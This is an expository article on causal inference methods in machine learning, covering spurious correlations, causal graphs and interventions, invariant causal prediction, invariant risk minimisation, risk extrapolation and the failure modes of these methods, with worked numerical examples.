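# Causal inference methods in machine-learning fairness and robustness

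## Spurious correlation, causal graphs and interventions

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. Economists and epidemiologists developed most of its methods because they can seldom run the experiments they want and must rely on records instead. Machine-learning researchers now use these methods to study robustness and fairness. Robustness is a predictor's ability to keep working when the data change, and it raises a causal question because whether a pattern persists after a change depends on what produced it. Fairness also raises a causal question. To claim that a decision depended on a person's sex is to claim something about what the decision would have been had their sex been different, and a correlation between sex and decisions does not settle that.

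### Cows, camels and pooled data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network does well on such photographs but misclassifies cows on a beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

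Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial image recogniser was 99% confident of a cow in a pasture, but its top labels for cows by the sea were words like "water" and "beach". They then measured the effect of a change of location using camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of images from the ten locations where it had trained and 41% from nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery behind the animal is probably not the whole explanation, since cameras and lighting also differ between locations.

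Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and picks the predictor f with the smallest average error,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Nothing in the formula discourages the use of grass. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of the photographed cows stand in green pastures and one where 90% do. Suppose, to complete the example, that camels stand on sand just as often, and that a cruder rule based on the animal's shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. With equal numbers of pictures from each country, "green means cow" is right for 85% of the pool, and ERM, choosing between the two rules, takes the background. On cows at the beach that rule is never right.

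Each country here is an environment, or domain, which is a labelled part of the data with its own distribution. A hospital or a year can also be an environment. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on environments not included in training. The change from 80% to 90% was the only evidence in the training data that the background is unreliable, and pooling the data hides it. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same criticism of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets, a common practice that makes the two sets alike but destroys the record of what varied between sources.

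In robustness research, a spurious correlation is an association that helps prediction in the training data but weakens or reverses elsewhere. Statisticians use the term for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. A non-causal correlation can be safe to use for prediction if nobody intervenes on the variables involved. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night sky both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other, but one dependably predicts the other year after year.

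Large models trained on far more varied pictures still make mistakes of the cow-and-camel kind. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on synthetic pictures containing a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in sunshine. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of these questions correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary ones. The test overstates how common the problem is, because its builders started from another model's errors and kept only cues that lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by 30 points. But it does show that models not used in the selection, including o3, make these errors too. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, also rely on backgrounds, and that targeted retraining reduced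 the resulting errors.

### Causal graphs

To say which correlations will hold and which will not, one needs a description of how the data came about. A structural causal model supplies it as a set of equations, one for each variable:

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ).

Here paᵢ, the "parents" of xᵢ, are its direct causes, and εᵢ is noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. In the basic version, the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, stresses that the substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

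Three small graphs account for most of what follows. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give an example of the first: people without gum disease own more bookshelves. Wealthier and better educated people buy more books and also see the dentist more often, so the graph is

bookshelves ← social position → gum disease.

Social position is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The same authors suggest that social position acts on gum disease partly through knowledge of oral hygiene:

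social position → knowledge → gum disease.

Knowledge is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. In a collider the arrows meet. Ear infections and throat infections, in an example from *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study*, both send people to the same clinic:

ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection.

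Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value, or adjusting for it in an equivalent way. When Z is a confounder or mediator on the path between X and Y, conditioning on Z blocks that path. For a confounder, the joint distribution is P(z)P(x | z)P(y | z), and dividing by P(z) leaves P(x | z)P(y | z), so X and Y are independent given Z. For a mediator, the joint distribution is P(x)P(z | x)P(y | z), and dividing by P(z) gives the same product. For example, if book ownership and gum health are correlated only because both depend on social position, they are independent among people of equal social position.

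For the collider, the joint distribution is P(x)P(y)P(z | x, y). X and Y are independent, but conditioning on Z makes them dependent through the last factor. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection, independently, so that 10 have both. If everyone with either infection visits the clinic and nobody else does, the clinic sees 190 patients. Among them, 10 of the 100 with an ear infection also have a throat infection, compared with all 90 of those without an ear infection. The infections are still independent in the full population, so the correlation comes only from who is in the sample. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes for studies restricted to hospital patients. A data set that people or institutions have filtered can contain such correlations from the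 start.

Pearl's d-separation rule extends this to any graph. A path is blocked if it contains a confounder or mediator that we condition on, or if it contains a collider and we don't condition on the collider or any of its descendants.

Data can distinguish the collider graph from the other two, because its two causes are independent but become dependent when we condition on their common effect. The confounder and mediator graphs imply the same independencies, so no test of independence can distinguish them. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives a larger example, a graph of seasons, sprinklers and wet pavements in which some arrows can be reversed without changing any testable independence.

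### Seeing and doing

Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. The reading x on the pressure gauge closely tracks the pressure y in the boiler, so P(y | x), the distribution of pressure among occasions when the gauge shows x, is narrow. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change. The distribution of y after an intervention sets x is written P(y | do(x)), and here it equals P(y).

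In a structural causal model, the intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the idea to the economist Haavelmo, who in 1943 changed the one equation that determined income to work out what would happen if a government held income fixed. In 1960, Strotz and Wold deleted the equation instead.

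An invented example shows how the operation changes the numbers. Hospital A takes severe cases and gives most of them a new drug, while Hospital B takes mild cases and seldom uses the drug.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Both | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

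Seeing gives P(recovery | drug) = 58% and P(recovery | no drug) = 72%, and the drug looks harmful by 14 points. Yet it does better by 10 points in each hospital. The hospital is a confounder, with arrows to both drug and recovery, and the joint distribution is P(z)P(x | z)P(y | x, z), where z is the hospital. Intervening on the drug removes the factor P(x | z), the hospitals' prescribing habits. Summing what remains over the hospitals gives the back-door formula:

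P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Each hospital has half the patients. With the drug, the formula gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and without it, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. The raw figure of 58% used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because 80% of the people who took the drug were in the hospital with the severe cases.

The formula is valid for any set of variables Z that satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that no member of Z is a descendant of X and that Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore a poor policy. Mediators, for example, are descendants of X, and adjusting for one removes part of the effect under study. Fairness research uses this fact to split an effect into parts.

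Econometricians and epidemiologists more often write Y(x) for the potential outcome, the value Y would take for an individual under treatment x, regardless of the treatment that individual received. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) shows that the distribution of Y(x) across the population equals P(y | do(x)).

### Identification and estimation

The 10-point benefit depends on the graph as well as on the counts, and other graphs fit the same counts. Suppose that taking the drug affects which hospital patients go to, because those who take it need monitoring that is mostly available at A. The hospital is then a mediator and there is no confounder to adjust for, so the effect of the drug is the raw difference, a 14-point harm.

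Or suppose the drug does nothing. In hospital A, 480 patients are sturdy and would recover with or without it, 520 are frail and would not recover either way, and the doctors happen to treat 400 of each. In hospital B, the doctors treat 180 of the 820 sturdy patients and 20 of the 180 frail ones. These figures reproduce every cell of the table. Frailty is now a hidden confounder, and adjusting for hospital does not remove the confounding.

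Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions, and estimation means computing it from a finite sample. A larger sample helps only with estimation. The 90% in the table comes from 200 patients and has a standard error of about 2 points. With 20,000 patients the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, but we still could not tell whether the effect is a benefit of 10 points, a harm of 14 points, or zero.

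Stith and colleagues use the language of potential outcomes to list the assumptions that justify the back-door formula. The two that matter most here are positivity and ignorability. Positivity requires that each treatment occur in each group, which anyone can check in the counts. Ignorability requires that the choice of treatment within each hospital be independent of the potential outcomes. This assumption rules out the frailty explanation, and in practice no test on the observed data can confirm it. When no observed set of variables meets the back-door criterion, the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus may still yield a formula, which also relies on a graph. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the credibility of a causal claim depends mainly on whether its assumptions are plausible in their setting, and much less on the statistical method.

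### Why a mechanism should outlast a correlation

Replacing one equation in a model assumes that the others still hold. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called this property autonomy and credited the term to Ragnar Frisch. He illustrated it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road would give a very accurate relation between throttle position and top speed. This relation would be good enough for driving, but it might fail as soon as any working part changed, because it depends on all of them. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, however, describe single parts of the mechanism and still hold whatever happens to the other parts.

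Haavelmo also made this point with equations. Solving a system of several relations expresses each outcome as a function of the outside variables alone. The solved system describes the data as well as the original does. But if one of the original relations changes, the others still hold by definition, while the whole solved system is in general wrong.

In the two-hospital example, suppose that next year hospital A becomes cautious and gives the drug to 200 of its 1,000 patients, while the recovery rates in each cell of the table stay the same. Across both hospitals, recovery is now 280 of 400 (70%) with the drug and 960 of 1,600 (60%) without it. A model that had learned from the first year's pooled records that the drug goes with a worse outcome would now predict the wrong direction, even though no patient's response to the drug had changed. The association reversed because P(y | x) depends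 on the prescribing policy as well as the drug's effect, and the policy changed.

Robustness methods assume that real shifts change some mechanisms but leave the one producing the outcome intact. This assumption would fail if caution in hospital A freed nurses for other patients, because recovery rates would then change too. Robert Lucas raised the same objection in economics in 1976, when he blamed the poor forecasts of large economic models on relations that shifted with the policy regime. Pearl replies that the question is misspecified, because an intervention with side effects is a different intervention and the modeller has to include those effects. His logic is fair, but it helps only a modeller who knows what the side effects are.

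Haavelmo treated a relation's autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on which changes one has in mind. He distinguished it from how well the relation has held so far. A fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs the parts it depends on. He described finding autonomous relations as "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". Invariant risk minimisation and related methods are attempts to replace some of that art with a search, across several environments, for relations that have already held through a change.

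## Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the search for relations that hold across environments into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It looks for the direct causes of an outcome Y among p measured variables. The user needs neither a causal graph nor a record of what differed between the environments.

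### Testing every subset

In its linear form, ICP assumes that some subset S* of the variables satisfies the same equation in every environment e:

Yᵉ = μ + γ · Xᵉ(S*) + εᵉ.

The coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in S*. Everything else may change in any way. The direct causes of Y form such a subset if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

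The procedure tests every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one. For each subset, it regresses Y on S in the pooled data and computes the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values. It then compares the residuals from each environment with those from all the others, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances, and discards S if the tests detect a difference. Finally, it returns only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

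This intersection comes with a guarantee. Suppose the test wrongly discards a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, say 5%. Then S* survives with probability at least 95%. Whenever it survives, the intersection lies inside it, because intersecting S* with other sets can only remove members. So the output Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

Testing thousands of subsets does not weaken the bound, because ICP can include a false cause only if the test rejects the one subset S*. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false discoveries to 5%, while every other method's rate reached at least 40%.

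However, ICP often returns too few variables. With a single environment there are no differences to test, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the output is empty. Adding environments does not always help. For example, suppose the causal chain is A → B → Y and two environments differ only in the distribution of A. The subset {B} passes the test, but so does {A}, because every step from A to Y works the same way in both environments. The two subsets have no member in common, so ICP returns the empty set, even though B is a direct cause of Y.

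Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states that to prevent this, the relation with Y must vary across environments for every subset that omits a direct cause and every subset that includes a descendant of Y. The invariant subsets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no descendants, and their intersection is the set of direct causes. Real environments seldom vary this much. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) concludes that one typically cannot identify the causal variables without very many environments or special assumptions about nonlinearity. An empty output is therefore not evidence that Y has no causes among the variables.

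The guarantee also requires a test whose actual error rate matches its nominal rate. This is hard to achieve for nonlinear relations. Patel tried two natural test designs that should have discarded an invariant subset 5% of the time, but they discarded it 49% and 100% of the time.

### ICP on genes and pupils

Peters and colleagues tried ICP on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment held 160 ordinary samples, and the other held 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To check a predicted effect of one gene on another, they used the strain lacking the first gene, which they had kept out of the training data. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. Six of the eight ICP predictions they could check were correct. Random guessing succeeds about 9% of the time, and none of the four rival methods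 got more than two of its top eight right. Eight predictions is few for so many genes, however, and when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, the score fell to 9 out of 21.

They used their second data set, which covers 4,739 American pupils, to study which of 13 attributes affect whether a pupil goes on to earn a degree. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college from those who lived further away. Such a split is valid only if the splitting variable is not a consequence of the outcome Y. Distance meets this condition because it came before the degree. Splitting by later income would have conditioned on a descendant of Y.

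Of the 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Each attribute's confidence interval has to cover its estimates in all of these subsets, and only the 90% intervals for test scores and for having a father without a college degree excluded zero. Both effects are plausible, but the true causes are unknown, so the example provides little evidence about the method's accuracy.

### Why ICP does not suit pictures

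Thirteen attributes give 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets to test, and 30 would give more than a billion. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues used a standard regression method to preselect ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only subsets of at most three. This leaves 176 subsets per gene, but the shortcut fails if the preselection drops a true cause.

For linear models with two environments and exactly known covariances, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even deciding whether any non-empty subset of predictors has the same non-zero coefficients in both environments is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) points out that ICP can also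 miss true causes in moderate samples.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels, so a method for images has to construct the relevant variables before it can test whether they are invariant. A faster search over subsets of pixels would not be enough. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and about 10²³⁶ subsets, but none of them corresponds to the shape of a cow, because that shape can appear anywhere in the frame.

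### When an effect predicts better than a cause

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce their alternative with an example that has only three variables:

X₁ := noise with variance v
Y := X₁ + noise with variance v
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and v is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Someone who wants to predict Y has two noisy readings of it: X₁ is off by an error of variance v, and X₂ by an error of variance 1. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance, which gives

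Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(v + 1) + X₂ · v/(v + 1).

| Variables in the regression | Coefficients when v = 10 | Coefficients when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression of Y on its cause, X₁, stays the same across environments. Yet ERM, with equal amounts of data from each environment, gives coefficients of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂, because these fit the training data better. Their mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 when Y is predicted from X₁ alone.

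The ranking reverses if X₂ becomes less reliable. With v = 10 and the noise in X₂ raised from 1 to 100, ERM's error rises to 88, while the error from using X₁ alone stays at 10. If an intervention can set X₂ to any value, any rule that gives X₂ nonzero weight has unlimited worst-case error. An invariant rule therefore protects against such changes but is less accurate in every environment that resembles the training data. Gu and colleagues make this point with an example of cows and camels, in which a model that ignores the background loses accuracy wherever most of the animals are in their usual surroundings.

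ICP does badly on this example because it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. The residuals from X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the F-test rejects the true cause. The residuals from a pooled regression on X₂ have variances of about 0.96 and 0.98. A test on 1,000 observations per environment would usually miss that difference, and the slightly larger one for X₁ and X₂ together. Only {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} would then survive, so ICP would return X₂, an effect of Y, as its cause. With tens of thousands of observations, the tests would reject every subset and ICP would return no causes. Peters and colleagues expect this harmless outcome when a model's assumptions fail, but it depends on tests powerful enough to detect the failure.

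### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) drops the requirement of equal noise and replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation Φ is any function that turns the raw input into features, for example most of the layers of a neural network. A classifier w turns these features into a prediction, written w∘Φ. (In regression, w is simply the last step.) Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Writing Rᵉ for the expected loss in environment e, the problem is

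minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rᵉ(w′∘Φ).

The first line asks for accurate predictions, and the second for invariance. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average of Y given the features, so the constraint amounts to

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every feature value h that occurs in all of them.

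This is weaker than ICP's condition because only the average has to match, not the whole distribution of residuals. In the three-variable example, the representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies the constraint, since the best coefficient on it is 1 whatever v is, but the representation that keeps both variables does not. Discarding everything also satisfies the constraint, since Y averages zero in both environments. The first line of the problem is meant to exclude such useless solutions.

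The problem is hard to optimise because it has two levels. Checking whether Φ is admissible requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment, and every change to Φ changes all of those solutions. For a neural network, this would mean training a new classifier for each environment after every small update to Φ.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps to get IRMv1, a version that standard software can train. They first replace the constraint with a penalty on any w that is worse than the best classifier in some environment. The penalty is multiplied by a number λ, which sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

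The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, is hard to optimise. Let the representation be (X₁, cX₂) and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁. At c = 0, the representation no longer contains X₂ and the penalty is zero. At c = 0.01, the regression can undo the shrinking with a huge coefficient. For v = 10, the best weight on the second feature is 0.91/0.01 = 91, and the penalty exceeds 8,000. An optimiser moving c towards the correct value of 0 would therefore face a growing penalty until c reached exactly 0.

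The remedy is to measure how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the least-squares solution:

‖E[Φ(X)ᵀΦ(X)] w − E[Φ(X)ᵀY]‖².

This quantity is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it avoids the division that caused the problem. In the example it equals c²v², which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

One loophole remains. Halving all the features and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but divides this penalty by four. Repeating the trick makes the penalty vanish without making anything more invariant. Since Φ can absorb any rescaling, nothing is lost by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. For linear predictors, w can even be the single number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor with coefficients b is invariant exactly when b · ∇Rᵉ(b) = 0 in every environment, and the left side is the slope of the error when one multiplies all predictions by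 w and varies w around 1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the objective becomes

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

The term Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary training error in environment e. The gradient term measures how much that error would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If it is not zero, some rescaling would reduce the error in that environment, so w = 1 is not optimal there. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM with equal weight on each environment.

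At ERM's solution in the three-variable example, the slope is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so the error would fall in the first if the predictions were scaled down and in the second if they were scaled up. ERM stops there because the slopes cancel in the pooled data. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, so they don't cancel in its penalty. For the rule Ŷ = X₁, both slopes are zero. Setting both slopes to zero and solving gives only one other linear rule, which always predicts zero and has twice the error.

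However, IRMv1's result depends heavily on λ. The invariant rule Ŷ = X₁ has a total error of 30, compared with 1.9 for ERM's solution, so it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's solution only when λ exceeds about 41. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### How many environments

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it carries over to others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for linear data. Their theorem supposes that Y = Z₁ · γ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the stable variables Z₁. The learner sees only a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, which may be correlated with the noise, but some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from the mixture. The representation is a d × d matrix of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions. If it yields an invariant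 predictor in more than

d − r + d/r

training environments that differ enough from one another, then the predictor is invariant in all environments. With d = 10, this means 2 environments for a representation of rank 10, 8 for rank 5 and 20 for rank 1. A representation that discards more information needs more environments to vouch for it.

"Differ enough" is defined formally by a condition called linear general position, which ensures that each new environment rules out more candidates. Splitting one data set into two random halves would not rule out any more. The condition fails only for exceptional combinations of covariances, but users cannot verify it directly because its formula contains the noise ε, which can be computed only from the invariant rule they are looking for. The theorem also assumes that some relation holds in every environment, including the unseen ones.

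Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations such as neural networks, and later work has proved that IRM can fail in that setting. Arjovsky and colleagues also conjectured that two environments are often enough in practice, and their best-known experiment uses two.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test of invariance from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled each picture 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of these labels at random to get the final labels, so predicting from the digit alone is right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green, matching red to final label 1 and green to final label 0 in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

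A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%. In the test environment it is right only 10% of the time. A rule that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. ERM minimises training error, so it learns to use colour, just as it learned to use the background in the cow-and-camel example.

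| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, the most that any general rule based on colour and digit could reach, so the network must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy was above 10%, so it did not rely on colour alone. IRM's test accuracy was within about six points of that of the greyscale network, which receives no colour information. But IRM's accuracy fell by four points between training and test, so it had not removed the influence of colour entirely.

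IRM could detect the problem because colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A red picture therefore justifies more confidence in label 1 in the first environment than in the second, and the gradient penalty measures this mismatch. The digits justify the same confidence in both environments.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the settings were tuned on the test set, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which reused them. In real use the test environment is unavailable, and accuracy on held-out data from the training environments is misleading because it is highest when the network uses colour. In a benchmark that used only the training environments to choose the settings, IRM's advantage over ERM on this task disappeared. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-invented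 IRM, describes the evidence that it is superior to ERM as limited. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation and partly to the labels, since a single label carries only a few bits of information about which mechanism produced it.

### Risk extrapolation

The main variant of IRM, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences in average error between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* starts from the idea that future shifts will resemble the differences between training environments but may be larger. Its first version, MM-REx, minimises the worst value of a weighted sum of the training errors,

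max Σₑ λₑ Rᵉ, where the weights λₑ add up to 1 and none is below λ_min.

If λ_min is zero, the worst case is the worst training environment. Negative weights allow a worse case than that. On Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the loss, the colour rule has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and the digit rule has an error of 25% in both. Minimising the worst training error would select the colour rule, because 20% is less than 25%. But weights of 2 and −1 give the colour rule a weighted error of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while the digit rule's stays at 25%. Weights of 8 and −7 give the colour rule 90%, which is its error at test. The test environment lies on the straight line through the two training environments, which makes this data set unusually favourable to extrapolation.

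The version that most people use, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the errors:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ).

A large β forces the errors to be nearly equal, even if that means worse predictions in the easiest environment. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) argues that this formula does not follow from the extrapolation argument. One other justification is a theorem in the original paper, which states that in a linear model, a predictor with equal errors across three different interventions on each variable must be the causal one. In practice, few data sets contain so many interventions.

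With the settings inherited from IRM, V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test environment, about the same as IRM. It did better than IRM when the frequency of each digit, class or shade of colour also varied, because IRM has no mechanism for dealing with such changes in the inputs. V-REx was still fragile. In a search over 340 random settings at selected strong levels of imbalance, it beat guessing in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the type of imbalance, while IRM never did.

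Equal errors are the wrong target when some environments are noisier than others. In the three-variable example, the rule Ŷ = X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, while ERM's solution has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. ERM's errors are both lower and closer together, so V-REx prefers the spurious rule at every value of β. In the original paper's experiments, REx also performed poorly on simulated data of this kind, where IRM succeeded. Choosing between the methods therefore requires knowing whether the noise in Y varies between environments, which a modest sample may not reveal. The noise doubled when judged by the residuals from X₁ but hardly changed when judged by those from X₂.

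## Why invariant risk minimisation can fail

IRM can fail when there are too few environments, when the representation is nonlinear, or when the relation to be preserved is not a stable average of Y given the features. Its practical version, IRMv1, has an additional weakness.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and two groups of Gaussian features depend on it:

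z_c has mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment
z_e has mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which differ between environments.

The invariant features z_c represent things like the shape of a cow, and the d_e environmental features z_e represent things like the background. The learner sees only a mixture x = f(z_c, z_e) that preserves all the information in both. It has unlimited data from each of E training environments, so any failure comes from the objective rather than small samples.

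If f and the representation are linear and E exceeds d_e, every non-trivial predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses z_c alone, except in degenerate cases. In the same linear setting, if E is at most d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that also uses z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's solution depends on the background.

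The reason is a matter of counting equations. When a feature has mean ±m and variance s², its best coefficient is 2m/s². A weighted sum of environmental features, p · z_e, therefore has the same best coefficient in every environment if

p · μ_e = k σ_e² for each of the E environments,

where k is any constant. These are E linear equations in d_e + 1 unknowns, namely the weights p and the constant k. They have a nonzero solution whenever E ≤ d_e. Each new environment adds an equation, and beyond d_e environments only p = 0 normally remains.

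Suppose there are two environmental features, the colour of the ground and the brightness of the light, each with variance 1. For cows they average 1.5 and 0.5 in one country and 0.5 and 1.5 in another, and for camels the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but their sum averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels in both. A rule based on the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and is right 92% of the time. If the animal's shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance 1, a rule based on shape alone is right 84% of the time. The best rule that IRM allows combines shape with the sum and is right 96% of the time. Linear ERM gives the same rule. In a country where both environmental features are reversed, the rule's accuracy is 28%. A third training country would show that the sum's relation to the label varies, unless the two averages for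 cows there also happened to add up to 2.

Photographs probably have far more environmental features than any data set has environments. Simulations in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) agree with the theory, since with five spurious dimensions the methods came close to the best possible error only at about six environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proposes an algorithm for which the required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, but the algorithm needs extra assumptions about how the environments vary. The paper also proves that, even under those assumptions, ERM and IRM can fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of spurious dimensions.

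Researchers can also create environments on purpose. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on text classification with training sets that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. This approach works only for spurious correlations that researchers have already identified.

### Nonlinear representations

Rosenfeld and colleagues show with a counterexample that the counting argument does not extend to neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that it might, because if each environment's constraint removed one degree of freedom, enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor.

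In the space of environmental features, they draw a ball around each class average of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its samples. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only z_c. Outside them it outputs both z_c and z_e, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose. On nearly all the training data this predictor is identical to the invariant one. If the features have variance 1 and each ball has squared radius ε·d_e, the fraction of training samples outside the balls is at most

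exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, the fraction of examples outside the balls is about 3 in 100 trillion. IRMv1's penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction. A real data set would contain no such examples, so increasing the penalty weight λ would not help.

Nearly all samples from a sufficiently different test environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. If the background correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. The same construction shows that risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM can fail in this way.

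The theorem shows that the objective cannot exclude such a predictor, but it does not show that training will find one. To learn one, a network would have to change its behaviour right at the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every kind of digit appears in both colours in both training environments.

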